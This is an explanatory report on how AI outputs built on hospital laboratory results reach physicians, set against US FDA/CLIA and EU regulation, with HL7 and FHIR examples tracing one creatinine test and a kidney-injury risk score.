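# AI laboratory recommendations in hospital information systems: how they reach the physician and who answers for the final decision

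## How a laboratory result reaches the physician, and where AI joins in

Hospital laboratories measure substances in blood, urine and other specimens, and physicians use the results to diagnose, treat and monitor patients. Some hospitals now also run artificial intelligence (AI) models on those results. The output may be a warning, a risk score or a proposed action, and it appears in the patient record alongside the test results. People usually assume that the physician still makes the final decision, but how true that is depends on what the output is, where it appears and whether anyone has the time and information to check it.

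A laboratory uses its laboratory information system (LIS) to receive orders, track specimens, and check and release results. Physicians order tests and read results in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's patient record. Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision. CDS predates the current interest in AI, and much of it is simple, such as a notice that someone has already ordered the same test. Hughes and Jackups, in *Clinical Decision Support for Laboratory Testing* (2022), divide a CDS tool into a user interface, a clinical database and a knowledge base, which contains the rules for when and how the tool responds. Human experts write most of these rules, whereas in machine learning an algorithm derives patterns from past patient data.

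### One creatinine test, from order to action

In 1981 the pathologist George Lundberg described laboratory testing as a "brain-to-brain loop" that starts and ends with the clinician. *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* lists the loop's nine steps: ordering, collection, identification, transportation, separation, analysis, reporting, interpretation and action.

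A physician might order a creatinine test to check how a 68-year-old man's kidneys are working two days after an operation. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising level suggests that the kidneys are filtering less.

The physician places the order in the EHR by searching the test menu, picking from a saved list or opening an order set, which is a template of tests that often go together. Order sets have a large effect on what physicians order. *Creation and Use of an Electronic Health Record Reporting Database* (Kurant, Baron and colleagues, 2018) describes a nearly tenfold rise in orders for an expensive folate test at Massachusetts General Hospital. More than 90% of the orders came from a single anemia order set, and they fell back once the hospital replaced the expensive test with a cheaper folate test. The LIS had shown the rise but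 not the reason, because the name of the order set stays in the EHR. An AI model that runs on LIS data alone therefore has little information about how or why the physician ordered a test.

The person who places the order is responsible for it. US laboratory rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) require a written or electronic request from an "authorized person". The request must identify that person and, where appropriate, whoever will be responsible for using the result.

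A nurse or phlebotomist then draws the blood. The laboratory must have written procedures for collection, labelling and transport, keep the specimen matched to the right patient, and record when it arrives. The tube goes onto an analyser, a machine that measures the creatinine. eCFR's *§ 493.1425 Standard; Testing personnel responsibilities* makes the testing personnel responsible for processing the specimen, running the test and reporting the result. eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* makes the laboratory director responsible for the overall operation, including prompt and accurate reporting.

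At this stage the physician still sees nothing. The laboratory must first look for values that do not fit the patient's age, sex, diagnosis or other results, and many laboratories leave the first pass to software. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes such a system at a 535-bed university hospital in Türkiye. For creatinine, the software checks the analyser's quality control and error flags, interfering substances in the sample, the analyser's measuring range, dangerously abnormal values and an allowed range around the normal one. It also compares the result with any earlier one from the past 90 days. The largest change that it lets through is the reference change value:

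RCV = Z × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_W²)

Here CV_A is the percentage variation of the measurement itself, CV_W is the natural variation within one person, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula includes √2 because both results vary. For creatinine, the limit came to 17.9%.

Suppose the man's creatinine was 0.9 mg/dL yesterday and is 1.2 today. Many laboratories would count 1.2 as normal for a man, but a rise of 33% is well over the limit, so the software would hold the result for a specialist in clinical biochemistry. A person has to check it because a failing kidney and a tube with another patient's blood in it could both produce the same percentage rise.

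At Çinpolat's hospital, the software released 71% of results without human review. Only 21% of tubes had all their results released this way, because one tube usually yields several results and any that breaks a rule needs review. The median wait fell by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones.

After release, the result travels to the EHR as a structured electronic message. The laboratory must have a system that delivers it accurately and on time to its final destination, and must make its normal ranges available to the person who ordered the test. If a value suggests immediate danger to life, the laboratory must alert that person at once. If it later finds an error, it must notify them promptly and issue a corrected report. Under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, the laboratory director must also ensure that clients can consult the laboratory about what a result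 means for a specific patient.

The result is now in the physician's inbox. According to the American Medical Association's *Must all test results be reviewed by patients’ primary care physician?* (2025), the clinician who ordered the test is responsible for managing the result, not the patient's primary care physician. The association notes that this can fail when a resident orders a test and then moves to another department, or when a result arrives after the patient has gone home. It suggests, among other things, having a central team handle such results and sending results to the physician in charge of the visit instead of the one who entered the order. For the man with the rising creatinine, someone has to read the result, interpret it, and decide whether to give fluids, stop a drug that harms the kidneys, repeat the test or wait.

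### Four points where AI can attach

An AI model can join this path before a test is ordered, during the laboratory's work, when the result is reported, or afterwards. Many such uses have been proposed, but the evidence for them is limited. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, reviewed work published up to August 2026 and found that many applications are still supported mainly by retrospective data or by tests within the institution that built the model.

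Readers need three measures to interpret that evidence. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its flags that are correct.

**Is the test worth ordering?** Hospitals often repeat blood tests daily whether or not anyone expects a change. Liang et al. (2025) built SmartAlert, a machine-learning tool inside the EHR that predicts when a patient's next results will be stable, so that the physician can skip the repeat. They tested it on complete blood counts in a randomized pilot covering 9,270 admissions.

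A large language model can attempt something broader by proposing the whole list of tests. Zayed, Frans and Delvaux (2025), in *Evaluating large language models as clinical laboratory test recommenders*, tried this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced with much stronger models. They had it write 15 fictional cases, ten from general practice and five from an emergency room. Panels of three clinicians and one laboratory specialist then chose the tests each patient needed from a Belgian hospital's menu of 1,259. In separate sessions, GPT-4o generated its own lists, ten times per case with a plain instruction and ten times with an instruction to reason step by step.

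With the plain instruction, 68% of the tests GPT-4o proposed were on the experts' list (PPV, which the study calls precision), and it proposed 51% of the tests on that list (sensitivity, or recall). Step-by-step reasoning made it more selective, raising PPV to 82% but lowering sensitivity to 41%. Specificity means little here, because a model that proposed nothing would still be right about nearly every test on such a long menu.

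Many of the tests GPT-4o missed were routine. Eleven of those it frequently left out belong to the comprehensive metabolic panel, a standard American bundle that includes creatinine. The Belgian menu has no such bundle, so the model had to name each test separately. Zayed and colleagues argue that physicians would seldom forget these tests in practice, which is probably right. The unnecessary proposals are harder to excuse, since 56% of them were not on any expert's individual list either. The model's repeated answers overlapped more (62% to 67%) than different experts' lists did (41%), but this is weak evidence in its favour, because ten runs of one program should differ less than several people do.

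The cases were fictional, and nobody assessed the reasons the model gave for its choices. A hospital would also want to know more than whether the model agrees with experts. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad want studies to count unnecessary extra tests, recommendations that clinicians reject and late diagnoses.

**Checking plausibility in the laboratory.** Blood drawn from an intravenous line can contain some of the drip fluid. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* explains that every count and concentration in a contaminated blood count drops, then recovers in the next uncontaminated sample. This regular pattern is well suited to machine learning. If the false drop goes undetected, it can lead to an unnecessary transfusion. In the man described above, dilution would lower the creatinine and could hide the rise altogether.

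Models can also take over part of the release step. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* cites a biochemistry system that passed 89.6% of results and cut invalid reports by nearly 80% compared with fixed rules. Rare errors are harder to catch. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad discuss a study of a model meant to detect tubes that held the wrong patient's blood. In a simulation where such mix-ups were rare, the model's positive predictive value ranged from 0.01 to 0.67 depending on the threshold, which means that at the lowest value 99 of every 100 flags were false.

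When the result arrives, a model can add an estimate of what it suggests. Hughes and Jackups describe a University of Chicago model that uses about 60 variables, including laboratory values, vital signs and nursing assessments, to estimate a patient's risk of serious kidney injury within 48 hours. In a prospective study at several centers, its area under the curve was 0.85 to 0.86. This means that, given one patient who went on to have the injury and one who did not, the model gave the first a higher risk score about 85% of the time. For the man with a creatinine of 1.2, such a score could prompt the physician to look again at a result that seemed unremarkable.

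The best-known example of AI recommending what to do after a result comes from sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The EHR vendor Epic sells a model that estimates the probability of sepsis from laboratory and other data. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the physician sees an alert with an order set for fluids, blood cultures, antibiotics and a lactate test, and can act on it in a few clicks. An outside evaluation cited by Hughes and Jackups found that the model predicted sepsis much less well than Epic had reported, with an area under the curve of 0.63 (0.5 is no better than chance) compared with Epic's 0.76 to 0.83.

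### What physician-in-the-loop means

Physician-in-the-loop is an arrangement in which an AI output affects a patient's care only after a physician has seen it and chosen what to do. A sepsis alert fits this definition if nothing changes in the patient's care until the physician signs the orders. People also use the phrase, or the looser "human in the loop", for several arrangements that protect the patient less.

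Review after the fact oversees the model rather than any one decision. A committee that reads fifty of last month's outputs may discover that a model is failing and get it fixed, but the fifty patients have already been treated.

Automatic action is designed to proceed without the physician. Laboratories have done this for years with reflex testing. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, defines reflex testing as the automated addition of tests according to preset algorithms. If a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone is out of range, the system adds a free thyroxine test without anyone's approval. Experts chose the rule in advance, but nobody judges the individual case. However, not every procedure called "reflex" is fully automatic. Kurant and colleagues describe a "reflex protocol" at their hospital for suspected abnormal blood proteins, in which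 a laboratory medical director reads the results and the patient's record before deciding whether to add the follow-up test.

Physicians also label data to train models. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes a project in which experts reviewed six months of very high glucose results and marked which came from samples contaminated with intravenous fluid. An algorithm learned from those labels, and the team turned what it had learned into a procedure for laboratory staff. Although the procedure drew on expert judgment, in use it caught 14 of 43 contaminated samples, a sensitivity of about a third.

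A hospital that adds a model anywhere between the order and the response therefore has to establish whether the output is a measurement, a forecast, advice or an instruction. It also has to decide how to present the output to the physician, find out whether the physician really checks it, and decide who answers for the decision when the output is wrong.

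## Result, prediction, recommendation or directive: what the AI output is

An AI output about a laboratory test can be a result, a prediction, a recommendation or a directive. A result states what the laboratory found in a specimen. A prediction estimates something that nobody has yet measured or knows. A recommendation proposes an action and leaves the choice open. A directive gives one diagnosis or action as the answer, so the physician can only accept or refuse it. The man whose creatinine rose from 0.9 to 1.2 mg/dL could be the subject of all four (the risk figure and the drug here are invented):

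| Output | What the physician might see | What the physician has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL | Whether the value fits the patient or needs repeating |
| Prediction | 30% risk of serious kidney injury within 48 hours | Whether the model suits this patient, and what drove the score |
| Recommendation | Consider fluids, stopping ibuprofen, or a repeat test | Whether one of the options is right, and whether a better one is missing |
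| Directive | Stop ibuprofen | Whether the instruction is right, with no alternative on the screen to compare it with |

The difference has legal consequences. In the United States, much depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. If it does, the maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the evidence that the product works. Otherwise, the FDA does no such review, and the law relies on the physician being able to check the advice.

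### The four criteria in US law

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA has revised its reading of that exclusion several times. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list drafts in 2017 and 2019, a final version in September 2022 and a new one on January 6, 2026, which FDA reissued on January 29. That last version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is the current one. The guidance is not binding, but the statute is. Software escapes device status only if it meets all four of the statute's criteria:

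1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a product for testing specimens outside the body), or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
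4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely mainly on them.

All four criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do. A product can meet the last one even if nobody on a busy ward opens the explanation.

The first two criteria concern the software's input, and FDA illustrates them with potassium. An analyser produces an electrical or optical response to the specimen, and the software that converts this response into a potassium level is a device because it processes a signal. Once the resulting value, such as 4.0 mmol/L, is in the EHR, it is medical information, and using it does not by itself make a second program a device.

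The line is less clear when results come in a series. FDA uses the word "pattern" for multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal. One blood glucose result is information, whereas the stream from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives examples. It accepts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel. Another example involves troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. FDA classes software that uses repeated troponin readings over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack as a device, partly because it regards those readings as a pattern. Daily creatinine values look more like the metabolic panel. Creatinine measured every six hours could fall into either category, since FDA doesn't specify how frequent results must be to form a pattern.

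The FDA takes medical information to mean information that clinicians would generally discuss with each other or with a patient, and its relevance to care must rest on well-understood and accepted sources. Test results generally qualify if the software uses them in line with the test's FDA-required labelling. This condition is a problem for hospitals because tests that laboratories develop themselves often have no such labelling.

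The FDA counts a list of options, a ranked list or a set of possible next steps as a recommendation, but not a specific diagnosis, treatment or instruction. Taken literally, this means that when only one option is sensible, makers could avoid regulation by adding alternatives that no physician should choose.

FDA deals with this through enforcement discretion, which leaves a legal requirement in place that the agency does not intend to enforce. The policy covers software that meets the other criteria and offers a single output when only one option is clinically appropriate. One example is software that names a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another gives a single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when the alternatives are very unlikely. Such software is still legally a device, so its makers depend on a policy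 that FDA can revise. FDA also gives no general test for when only one option is appropriate, so in practice the maker will have to judge that first.

**Time-critical uses.** Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the independent-review criterion because FDA thinks the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. FDA also expects time pressure to worsen automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. According to Faruq and Deoras, FDA used to count urgency against software under the recommendation criterion too, but no longer does.

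FDA lists as a device any software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and then raises an alarm. A sepsis alert is therefore regulated even if the attached order set gives the physician several choices.

### What the physician must be able to see

To meet the independent-review criterion, FDA recommends giving the physician:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for;
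- the input data it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good they must be;
- a plain-language account of the method, such as an expert panel or machine learning;
- a description of the data behind it, so that the physician can judge whether they represent his or her own patients;
- the results of the clinical studies that validated it, including groups in which it performs unevenly or nobody has tested it;
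- the facts about this patient that bear on the output, and any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Makers may use another approach if it achieves the same end. Only the patient-specific information has to come with the output, and the other items can go in the labelling, which a physician may never read during a shift. FDA also warns against information overload and suggests showing what matters most to the decision first, with further detail available.

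A mammography example shows how much information FDA expects the physician to have. The hypothetical software analyses the medical record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The use is not urgent, and the labelling states the purpose, the users and the patients. FDA still calls the software a device because the physician cannot tell which information it took from the record, whether the developers kept their training and validation data separate, or which variables mattered most for this patient.

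That is a demanding standard for machine learning. Even with good accuracy, the University of Chicago kidney-injury model would meet it only if the physician also knew which of its 60 or so variables had raised this man's score and whether any were missing.

### Hard cases

**Heart risk from a BNP test.** Brain natriuretic peptide (BNP) is a hormone that the heart releases under strain. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and BNP falls under FDA's policy of non-enforcement. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that FDA intends to oversee. Faruq and Deoras attribute this to the independent-review criterion. The software is also a device if the maker adds gene-variant data without established relevance to the recommendation, because of its inputs.

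Faruq and Deoras class the long-term version as failing the recommendation criterion, with FDA choosing not to enforce its requirements. A bare risk estimate proposes no action, yet FDA groups it with specific outputs rather than with lists of options. Under this scheme, a prediction is legally closer to a directive than to a recommendation, which is not how most physicians would see it.

FDA does not specify where the cutoff falls between 24 hours and "future." Its non-enforcement examples include an estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. Its device examples include software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily heart rate, blood pressure and similar data. A forecast of kidney injury within 48 hours is probably a device because it is close to the 24-hour case and the physician would have to act quickly.

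**Fluids from a daily metabolic panel.** This panel measures salts, glucose and markers of kidney function. FDA accepts software that interprets a hospital patient's panel each day and recommends several options for intravenous fluid, and sometimes follow-up tests, as long as the physician can review the basis for the recommendations. Such software is close to what the man with the rising creatinine needs. Physicians normally choose a patient's fluids the same day, so the example also shows that a same-day decision is not necessarily "time-critical". If the software offered only one fluid when two were reasonable, it would fail the recommendation criterion and the non-enforcement policy would not cover it.

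FDA's examples of non-device software include software that tells a professional a test order is redundant and advises cancelling it, again subject to independent review. This advice is a single specific action, so FDA is less strict here than its general reading of "recommendation" would suggest, possibly because the physician can easily verify a duplicate by looking at the earlier order.

It is not always so clear that a test is redundant. In a comment letter on Medicare payment, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP, 2026) argued that repeat testing is often medically necessary, for instance to update earlier findings as a disease progresses, and urged a narrow definition of "duplicative". AMP represents people who perform these tests and was writing mainly about genetic and molecular ones, but the point also applies to ordinary blood tests. The SmartAlert tool goes further than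 FDA's example because it predicts that a blood count will be stable, which nobody can verify by looking up an old order. A maker could not safely assume that the redundancy example covers such a tool.

Sequencing results can be stored in a variant call format file, which lists where a patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence. FDA regards this file as a pattern, so software that uses it to recommend FDA-approved treatments is a device, even if it offers several options. If a physician types in the specific mutation found by an FDA-authorized lung cancer test, software that lists the matching approved drugs can stay outside device regulation. Both programs connect a mutation to a treatment, but in the second case an authorized test has already turned the raw data into a finding.

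A model could instead use age, diagnoses and routine blood results, without any genetic data, to predict what a genetic test would show. Its inputs look like ordinary medical information, so it could pass where the variant-file software fails, but its output also matters. "Consider genetic testing" is a next step for the physician to weigh, whereas "82% likely to carry the variant" is a specific output that would need the non-enforcement policy. Neither is a genetic result, because no one has examined the patient's DNA. A physician who started treatment based on the 82% figure would be mistaking a prediction for a test result.

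### The objection that wording decides too much

These cases expose a weakness in the classification, because makers can partly choose their regulatory category by changing what the screen shows. Suppose a model ranks three reasonable fluids for a patient. The software can avoid device status if it shows all three, but it is a device if it shows only the top one. The calculation and its error rate are the same in both cases, and a hurried physician might pick the first item either way. Makers have a similar choice with the time horizon, since a company could market a short-term risk model as a long-term one and leave hospitals to discover its short-term use.

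The reply is that device law has always depended on intended use, and that intended use affects safety. A physician given a ten-year heart risk has time to read the study behind the score, talk to the patient and revisit the decision next week. None of this is realistic with a 24-hour risk, so it makes sense for a regulator to examine the software beforehand. The input rules are also hard to evade by rewording, because software that analyses a raw signal is a device however it displays the result.

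This reply is convincing on time but much less so on wording. The non-enforcement policy does help, because a maker with one appropriate answer no longer gains anything by adding bad ones to the list. Where several answers are reasonable, offering a list instead of a single choice protects patients only if physicians consider the rest of the list. A hospital should therefore read "non-device" as meaning that the maker has designed the software so that a physician could check it, not that the software is low risk.

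### When the laboratory releases the output

A hospital laboratory might include an AI output in its own report, next to the creatinine. Whether that makes the output a test result and whether the software is a device are separate questions, and the same software can raise both. US laboratories work under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers. Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026) explains that FDA evaluates whether a device is safe and effective, while CLIA governs facilities that examine human material to produce diagnostic information.

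A calculated value can still be a result. Laboratories routinely report an estimated kidney filtration rate calculated from creatinine, age and sex, and the CLIA rules on test reports expressly cover results that come from calculated data. A kidney-injury forecast is less directly tied to the specimen. It may depend on vital signs and nursing notes as much as on blood, and it concerns an injury that has not happened yet.

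How CLIA applies to such outputs is unsettled. On July 16, 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a request for information. They asked which kinds of interpretation after the measurement belong to the testing process, what part AI plays in them, and how laboratories verify the software. They also asked about "data-only" facilities, which interpret genetic data or images, or calculate risk, without handling a specimen. These facilities may or may not need a CLIA certificate. Comments closed on September 14. *The Future of Lab Compliance* (2026), from the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, notes that the request itself changes no requirement.

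Two weeks earlier, CMS had taken a firmer position in a proposal about Medicare payment. Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* describes a plan to stop paying for ten software analyses as laboratory tests, on the reasoning that these secondary analyses do not need a CLIA-regulated laboratory. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) lists genomic and digital pathology data among the inputs to such software, and its author doubts that organizations outside CLIA are allowed to do the work. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) called CMS's account of the testing process inaccurate and asked it to withdraw the proposal. According to Discoveries in Health Policy, the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, places clinical AI under the CLIA laboratory director. Both organizations represent people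 who run laboratories and have an interest in keeping the work there. *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) reports that CMS finalized the wider payment rule in early November, so a laboratory that bills for one of the ten analyses needs to check how the final text treats it, although a payment category would not determine what CLIA requires.

Until CMS decides, a laboratory that prints an AI score in its own report would be prudent to treat the score as a result, with the same duties to verify, explain and correct it. The report should still label the score as a forecast. If the hospital's informatics team runs the model in the EHR and the laboratory only supplies the creatinine value, the case for calling the score a laboratory result is much weaker.

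**Laboratory-developed tests.** A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and uses. In 2024, FDA issued a rule phasing in device regulation of these tests. A federal district court in Texas struck the rule down on March 31, 2025, reasoning that such a test is a professional service, not a manufactured product. FDA formally withdrew the rule that September. CLIA still applies to these tests, and Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026) notes that the July request also covers how laboratories should validate them.

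A hospital laboratory might argue that a model it wrote for its own test is part of the testing service and therefore outside FDA's authority. This argument is plausible for an algorithm that turns the laboratory's own measurement into its reported result. It is harder to make for a model that collects data from across the EHR and advises on treatment, because in 2016 Congress set specific conditions under which decision support software is not a device. The ruling gives little protection to a company that sells software to the laboratory, because the company is selling a product.

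The EU's 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostics expressly includes software in its definition of a diagnostic device. The definition covers products for examining human specimens to provide information about, among other things, disease, predisposition to disease or the likely response to treatment. It can therefore cover software that makes predictions as well as software that reports measurements. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exclusion for advice that a physician can independently review, so explaining the output well does not exempt the software. The EU AI Act adds human oversight duties for many of these products.

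Under EU guidance, the maker of software that combines laboratory results with other data weighs which source matters most to the software's purpose. A kidney-risk model that uses only blood results would come under the diagnostics regulation, while one that depends mainly on vital signs and nursing assessments would come under the regulation for other medical devices. Hospitals may make and use their own diagnostic devices under lighter rules if they meet conditions that include having a suitable quality management system and not transferring the device to another legal entity. A hospital that wrote its own kidney model could use this exemption for its own patients, but would lose it if it passed the model on to a separately owned hospital.

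## How a prediction is passed into the record and shown

A hospital with a kidney-injury model still has to connect it to the laboratory's results and to a screen that a physician reads. Suppose the specialist has released the man's creatinine result of 1.2 mg/dL, and the hospital's model uses it to calculate the 30% risk shown earlier. The model and its numbers are fictional, but the message formats and connections are real. These formats and connections affect who sees the prediction, how long it stays in the record and whether anyone notices when it is wrong.

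### From a creatinine result to a risk score

Many laboratory systems send results to the EHR in version 2 of a messaging standard from HL7, an organization that writes rules for exchanging health data. HL7's *ORU* describes the message type that carries results. A patient segment comes first, then a segment for the order, then an OBX segment for each observation. The man's creatinine might look like this:

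```
OBX|1|NM|2160-0^Creatinine^LN||1.2|mg/dL|0.7-1.3|N|||F|||202611030540
```

Vertical bars separate the fields, and the receiving program identifies each one by its position.

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | NM | The value is a number |
| 3 | 2160-0^Creatinine^LN | The test's code and name, and the catalogue the code comes from (LOINC, an international list of test codes) |
| 5 | 1.2 | The value |
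| 6 | mg/dL | The unit |
| 7 | 0.7-1.3 | The laboratory's normal range |
| 8 | N | Within the normal range |
| 11 | F | Final result |
| 14 | 202611030540 | Date and time of the observation |

The line does not show the rise since yesterday, because yesterday's 0.9 came in a separate message.

HL7's newer standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), divides the record into units called resources, which programs can request one at a time over a network. HL7's *FHIR CI-Build* defines the Observation resource as measurements and simple assertions about a patient. The DiagnosticReport resource groups the observations that belong to one report. Hospitals often need to translate between the two standards. NHS North West Genomics' *Message Definition* (2024) maps the result message to a DiagnosticReport and each ordinary OBX segment to an Observation.

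The model needs a trigger, and CDS Hooks, HL7's standard for calling outside decision support from within the electronic health record (EHR), seems the obvious choice. A hook is a named moment in a clinician's work, such as opening a patient's chart. When a hook occurs, the EHR sends a request to an outside service, which replies with "cards" for the EHR to display. HL7's *CDS Hooks* describes the general method, and a separate library defines the hooks.

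The library has no hook for the arrival of a result. HL7's *IP Review*, part of the library's working version, lists hooks for opening a chart, selecting, signing and dispatching orders, booking appointments, and the start and end of an encounter. It also mentions draft hooks for medication refills and additions to the problem list. In *docs / PR #193 Result review hook*, a contributor, yashaskram (2018), proposed a hook for reviewing results, but the maintainers asked for the idea to go on a wiki instead. CDS Hooks' *Proposed Hooks* includes "lab-report-create", which would fire when a new report reaches the EHR, with or without a user present. Any card would wait in a queue for staff to review.

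The underlying difficulty is that CDS Hooks is designed for a clinician who is at the screen, but the man's result may arrive at six in the morning, when nobody has his chart open.

The hospital therefore needs another trigger. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework that Stanford built to run its researchers' models inside its Epic record system. The framework supports event triggers, which fire when someone signs an order or admits a patient, and timed triggers, which run the model on a batch of patients at set intervals. One of the paper's examples of a timed trigger runs a model for acute kidney injury every fifteen minutes. A fifteen-minute delay matters little for a forecast that looks 48 hours ahead. A hospital could also have a program monitor result messages and run the model whenever a creatinine result appears.

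The choice of trigger also determines which patients get a score. A model that runs on every inpatient will score some whose last creatinine result is three days old, while one that runs on each new creatinine result will miss untested patients. Corbin and colleagues advise developers to choose the trigger before selecting patients for testing the model, so that those patients match the ones it will score in use.

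**The inputs.** At Stanford, an event trigger sends the model's server little more than the patient's identifier, and the server then asks the record for everything else. For the man's creatinine, the request might be:

```
Observation?patient=4471&code=2160-0&_sort=-date&_count=2
```

This request fetches the two most recent observations with the LOINC code for creatinine. Similar requests would fetch his age, diagnoses, drugs and blood pressure. CDS Hooks also offers prefetch, in which the service registers its requests beforehand and the EHR sends the data with the call, because HL7 wants services to answer in about half a second.

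Researchers usually train models on a data warehouse, a cleaned copy of the record that may be a day or more behind. Stanford's framework trains models on the warehouse but reads live data from Epic's working database. Its developers therefore have to match every item in one to its equivalent in the other, which causes much of the difficulty.

**The write-back.** The server converts the inputs into the form the model learned from, runs it and gets 30%. FHIR has a resource for such outputs, RiskAssessment. A shortened version of the man's might read:

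```
{
  "resourceType": "RiskAssessment",
  "meta": { "security": [ { "code": "AIAST" } ] },
  "status": "final",
  "method": { "text": "Kidney-injury model, version 3" },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/4471" },
  "occurrenceDateTime": "2026-11-03T06:16:00Z",
  "performer": { "reference": "Device/kidney-model" },
  "basis": [
    { "reference": "Observation/creatinine-nov-3" },
    { "reference": "Observation/creatinine-nov-2" }
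  ],
  "prediction": [ {
    "outcome": { "text": "Serious kidney injury" },
    "probabilityDecimal": 30,
    "whenPeriod": { "start": "2026-11-03T06:16:00Z",
                    "end": "2026-11-05T06:16:00Z" },
    "rationale": "Creatinine up 33% since yesterday"
  } ]
}
```

In HL7's *Resource RiskAssessment*, the "performer" field identifies the software that made the assessment, and "basis" lists the data it used. "Prediction" holds the outcome, its probability and the period it applies to. An optional "mitigation" field describes ways to reduce the risk. If a developer writes "stop ibuprofen" there, the prediction becomes a directive, which has legal consequences.

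HL7 prefers that risk assessments use the RiskAssessment resource for consistency, but it allows a single risk to be recorded as an ordinary Observation. Developers may be tempted to use an Observation because record systems can already display it. In FHIR release 4B, HL7 gave RiskAssessment a maturity level of only 1, so a hospital should check how its own system handles the resource before relying on it.

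The code AIAST near the top stands for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires it on every resource that AI has produced or altered, even if AI supplied only one element. Version 1.0.0 of the guide is still a working build and could change. After balloting an earlier version, HL7 made the label mandatory and added a way to record how certain an AI inference is.

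The label deliberately omits how much of the content came from AI and whether a clinician reviewed it. Those details belong in a separate Provenance resource, which can identify the model, its inputs and the person who verified the output. HL7 leaves Provenance optional and warns that receiving systems should not take its absence to mean that no AI was used. A hospital that expects to account for these decisions later should require it. Even then, a name in the verifier field proves only that the system recorded a review, which may have been cursory.

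At Stanford, a score can appear in a column of the inpatient list, and hovering over it shows its recent trend and the inputs that contributed most. The score can also appear in a flowsheet, the grid where staff track vital signs, or in a physician's message inbox. An alert can interrupt the physician's work. The physician might see "30%" beside the man's name on the morning patient list, an hour after the model ran.

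Writing a score back to the record depends more on the vendor than reading data does. Corbin and colleagues needed a proprietary Epic interface for the score column, but not for flowsheets or inbox messages. In the United States, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from ONC, the office that certifies record software, lists the need to "move beyond read-only interactions" as a future priority. The rule does not yet give hospitals a standard way to display a prediction on the screen.

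### Four routes to the physician

Besides the score column, a hospital can deliver the prediction in four main ways. The table shows how each usually works, although local settings can change most of the entries.

| Route | When the physician sees it | How long it stays | Patient portal | How to correct it | What the system logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed as a result | When reading results | Permanently | Usually appears, like other results | Send a correction or deletion | Each version, with its time and status |
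| Comment on a result | Next to the creatinine | As long as the result | Usually appears with the result | Resend the result with a new comment | The text, which is hard to search or count |
| Card at ordering | On signing an order | Depends on the EHR | Normally absent | Show a new card at the next trigger | Acceptance or override, if the EHR reports it |
| Separate app | On opening the app | Depends on the app | Absent unless the app writes to the record | Recalculate when the app opens | Whatever the developer chose to record |

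Filing the forecast as a result gives it the widest reach, because it can then appear in trend graphs and be sent to other hospitals. The laboratory can also correct it through an established procedure. However, the forecast will appear in a column of measurements, and a hurried reader could mistake it for one. The AIAST label helps only if the receiving software shows it, and an interface that converts the resource into a version 2 message may drop the label. The safest precaution is to put the warning in the name of the result itself, such as "Kidney injury risk (AI forecast)".

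A comment keeps the forecast next to the result that prompted it. In HL7 version 2 messages, a notes segment can follow any OBX segment, according to Rhapsody, a vendor of integration software. However, the laboratory must either delay the creatinine result until the model has run or release it first and send the report again with the forecast. HL7 has a status for the second case, the appended report, which adds information without changing the original values, but physicians may see the same creatinine result arrive twice and wonder what changed.

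Cards work best when the prediction bears on the order being written. HL7's *order-sign* describes a hook that fires when a clinician is ready to sign an order that is still a draft. If the man's physician were about to prescribe ibuprofen, this would be a very good time to show a card about his kidneys. But if the physician had nothing to order until the afternoon, the card would not appear until then, which would be too late.

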